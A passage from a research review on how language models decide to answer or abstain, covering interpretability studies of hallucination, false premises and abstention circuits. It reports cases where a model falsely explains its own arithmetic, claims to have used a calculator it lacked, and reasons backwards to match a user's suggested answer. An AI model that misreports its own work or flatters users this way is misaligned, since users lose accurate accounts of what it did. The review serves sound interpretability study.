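Altering the activity is a better test of cause. A researcher switches a part off, amplifies it or replaces its output with output recorded on another prompt, then checks whether the reply changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran such tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they replaced the activity representing Texas with activity representing California, it answered "Sacramento". Since the prompt was the same, the replaced activity must have changed the answer.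 A good experiment also alters randomly chosen parts, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect.

### Declining by default

Single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million "features" that more often correspond to one recognisable concept. They traced how these features influenced each other on a given prompt and tested the resulting diagram by altering the original model.

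When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it couldn't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened these features on the Jordan question, it sometimes expressed uncertainty.

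The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Substantially weakening the known-answer features made the model decline. With no features altered, the model declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors.

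The default depends on the chat format. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the same model continued with "Pickleball".

Contrary to expectation, strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Many effects also appeared only when the researchers changed the features far beyond their normal levels, which suggests that the diagram leaves out much of the mechanism. Recognition of names also can't explain every failure to abstain, because a maths problem with a missing number may contain no names.

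### An addition and an invented cosine

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One produced a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. The other computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

When the model was asked how it got 95, its reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as schools teach. Lindsey and colleagues found that it had used the same parallel paths in this conversation, so the explanation was false although the answer was right. Sahoo and colleagues' study did not compare explanations with the internal calculation in this way. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

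Some of the evidence for the second path comes from replacing a feature inside the model. The same 6-plus-9 feature was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

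The model couldn't compute cos(23423) directly. In one reply, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave a number. Lindsey and colleagues found no trace of a real calculation and think the model guessed, though their method could have missed a calculation.

In another version, the model had to multiply this cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and gave a cosine of about 0.8, whereas the cosine in radians is about 0.755. Suppressing the features for 4 or for division by 5 moved the reply away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested a different answer, the model's working led to that answer instead. For √0.64, which it could calculate, the model found the right root whatever the user suggested.

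The working in each of these replies would have looked plausible to a reader. Only the reply that worked backwards from the user's answer was sycophantic, since the user had not suggested an answer when the model claimed to have used a calculator. This suggests that false claims about calculations, like those in LinAlg-Bench, can have more than one cause.

Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The study therefore shows that these mechanisms exist in one model, but not how often each one operates.

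### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general mechanism in ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Half of their questions were unanswerable, either because nobody knows the answer, because the passage in question didn't contain it, or because one of several documents needed to answer was missing.

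They measured each model's choice just before its first word. Every possible next token has a score, and the margin is

highest score of a token that starts an answer − highest score of a token that starts an abstention,

where the second group includes words such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown". A lead of 3 makes a token about 20 times as probable as its rival (e³). A positive margin means that the model is about to answer, and the sign of the margin matched the full reply 97.6% of the time.

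To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to each promising attention head and block of neurons. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to turn every dial up in one run and down in another. The parts whose dials resisted this pressure make up the circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of all heads and blocks. Parts labelled as promoting answers tended to be in earlier layers than those labelled as promoting abstention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model often has information that a question is unanswerable, but that this information takes effect too late and too weakly to prevent an answer.

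Tripling the output of the abstention parts made the models abstain more often but no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. False answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7% of the unanswerable questions, while needless abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5% of the answerable ones. Since the two kinds of question were equally common, the overall error rate hardly changed, from 30.8% to 30.6%.

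The effect also differed between models. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that five of the models were about to answer, with the abstention parts at three strengths:

| Model | Normal | Tripled | Multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38.0% | 14.7% | 37.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 35.1% | 14.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 22.8% | 33.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.3% | 40.9% | 30.7% |
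| Gemma 3 12B | 27.9% | 25.6% | 10.8% |

The two Gemma models barely responded to tripling because their average margins on the questions they answered falsely started much higher, at about 11 to 12, compared with 1.5 to 3.6 for the other models. Those margins still fell by more than any other model's. At the extreme setting, the amplified parts outweigh nearly everything else in the model. Most models then returned to roughly their original rate, while the Gemma models improved. An adjustment tuned on one model family may therefore do little in another.

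Nguyen and colleagues got better results from reading the circuit's activity than from amplifying it. They trained a small network to decide from that activity whether the model should abstain. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and needless abstentions fell to 12.7%. These figures imply that false answers fell only to about 24.5%, so most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable questions. A similar network given activity from random parts outside the circuit reached only 69.4% accuracy.

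When Nguyen and colleagues switched off the parts of the models labelled as promoting answers, the models answered more often. On average, 31.7% of decisions changed from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% changed the other way. This result doesn't fit a simple contest between parts that favour answering and parts that favour abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the parts they switched off also carry much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions.

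Some of the test's labels are debatable too. In one case, a passage about a Scottish election states that many of Labour's key figures were not returned to parliament, and the question is "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. Nguyen and colleagues count this reply as a false answer to an unanswerable question, but it comes close to correcting the question's false premise.

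### Attention heads and false premises

Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, studied how Llama-2-chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters answer questions with false premises. They selected facts that each model could state when asked directly, such as that Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics. Then they asked a question with a wrong detail, such as why he won the 1920 prize. A reply counted as correct if it contained the true detail.

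To find the heads responsible, Yuan and colleagues ran each question twice, once as written and once with the false detail replaced by "XX". They then reran the original with one head's output taken from the "XX" version, and measured how much this helped the model recall the true fact. A few heads, mostly in the earlier layers, had far more influence than the rest. The researchers call these false premise heads.

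Blocking 5 of these heads at the false words raised the smaller model's accuracy on questions about films from 46.5% to 77.7%. Blocking randomly chosen heads left it at 46.2%. Blocking heads found with questions about prizes worked almost as well on the film questions, which suggests that the heads aren't specific to one subject. In the larger model, blocking 15 heads raised accuracy from 24.3% to 59.0%, but blocking heads found with prize questions resulted in accuracy between 38% and 63%, depending on the wording used to find them.

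This is good evidence that the heads affect the answer, but they may carry the false detail to later layers without being specialised in false premises. Blocking them would then work much like deleting "1920" from the question. The method also requires someone to mark the false words in advance, and the reported tests don't measure whether blocking the heads harms answers to questions with true premises.

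Later studies support a role for attention but don't directly replicate the findings about these heads. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) measured attention to a false claim in the prompt in ten models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. In all ten, average attention to the claim was higher on questions the model got wrong, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026), which also measured attention without changing it, found its hallucination signal spread over many heads, with no head position common to all three model families.

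Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave newer models 300 false claims, both alone and inside routine tasks. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they stood alone but only 10.0% inside a task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 99.0% to 68.3%. The tasks discouraged unrequested comments, so the models left some claims uncorrected because they were following instructions. In Qwen3.5-9B, when the model went along with a claim, attention to it was about 40% lower in early layers and at least twice as high in later layers. This seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' finding that false details had more influence in early layers when the model hallucinated, but the two studies make different comparisons, and a longer prompt spreads attention over more words. Adding correction-related activity to the middle layers raised the model's correction rate from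 0% to 58.2%, so an alteration can work in a newer model without targeting particular heads.

Attention heads can't be the whole cause, because a model without them also repeats planted falsehoods. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models, which were trained on the same text but carry information forward without it. At 2.8 billion parameters, the Pythia model repeated a planted falsehood in 650 of 666 cases (98%) and the Mamba model in 566 (85%), so attention made the problem worse.

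### One mechanism or several?

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination and several related failures share one underlying tendency, over-compliance, which means giving users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. In six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, they used right and wrong answers to trivia questions to find the neurons that predict hallucination, which made up fewer than 0.1% of all neurons. Amplifying these neurons generally made the models accept more false premises and misleading documents, give in more often when users disagreed, and follow more harmful instructions.

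Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated part of this work with Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They could again predict hallucinations from a few neurons, but altering those neurons had little effect. Switching off nine of them in Gemma lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so the drop may partly reflect more refusals. Of the 22 neurons selected using three sets of questions, 19 had activity closely matching that of unselected neurons, and none was selected for all three sets. The method can therefore find neurons that help predict hallucinations without identifying a unique cause.

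The four suspected triggers seem to involve different faults. When information is missing, the model may fail to suppress an answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* found that the effect of a familiar word can override "not". In arithmetic, the model can calculate wrongly or, as Qu and Gomes found, choose the wrong operations. None of these studies traced how a model produces a false entailment. The influence of familiar names that McKenna and colleagues found resembles the Karpathy case, but nobody has shown that the same parts of the model are responsible.

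The evidence fits several sources of wrong content better than a single one, though they may partly share a stage that determines whether the model answers. To test for a shared stage, researchers could use problems with a missing number to find the parts of the model that control abstention, then alter those parts while the model answers matched pairs of problems that differ only in negation, inference or calculation. If the same alteration reduced errors on all of these problems without causing needless abstentions, the case for one mechanism would be much stronger.

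Most of this work used open-weight models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is far older than Opus 5.5. The questions were mostly short and factual. Nguyen and colleagues' margin applies to a choice made before the first word, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens and change course several times.

Researchers have begun to study longer reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one set of probes to predict whether a maths problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would conclude that it was. The study then altered the model's activity along the directions the probes had found. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) used probes to look for where long solutions by 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models go wrong. Neither study traces a false step in a proof to the parts of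 the model that produced it.
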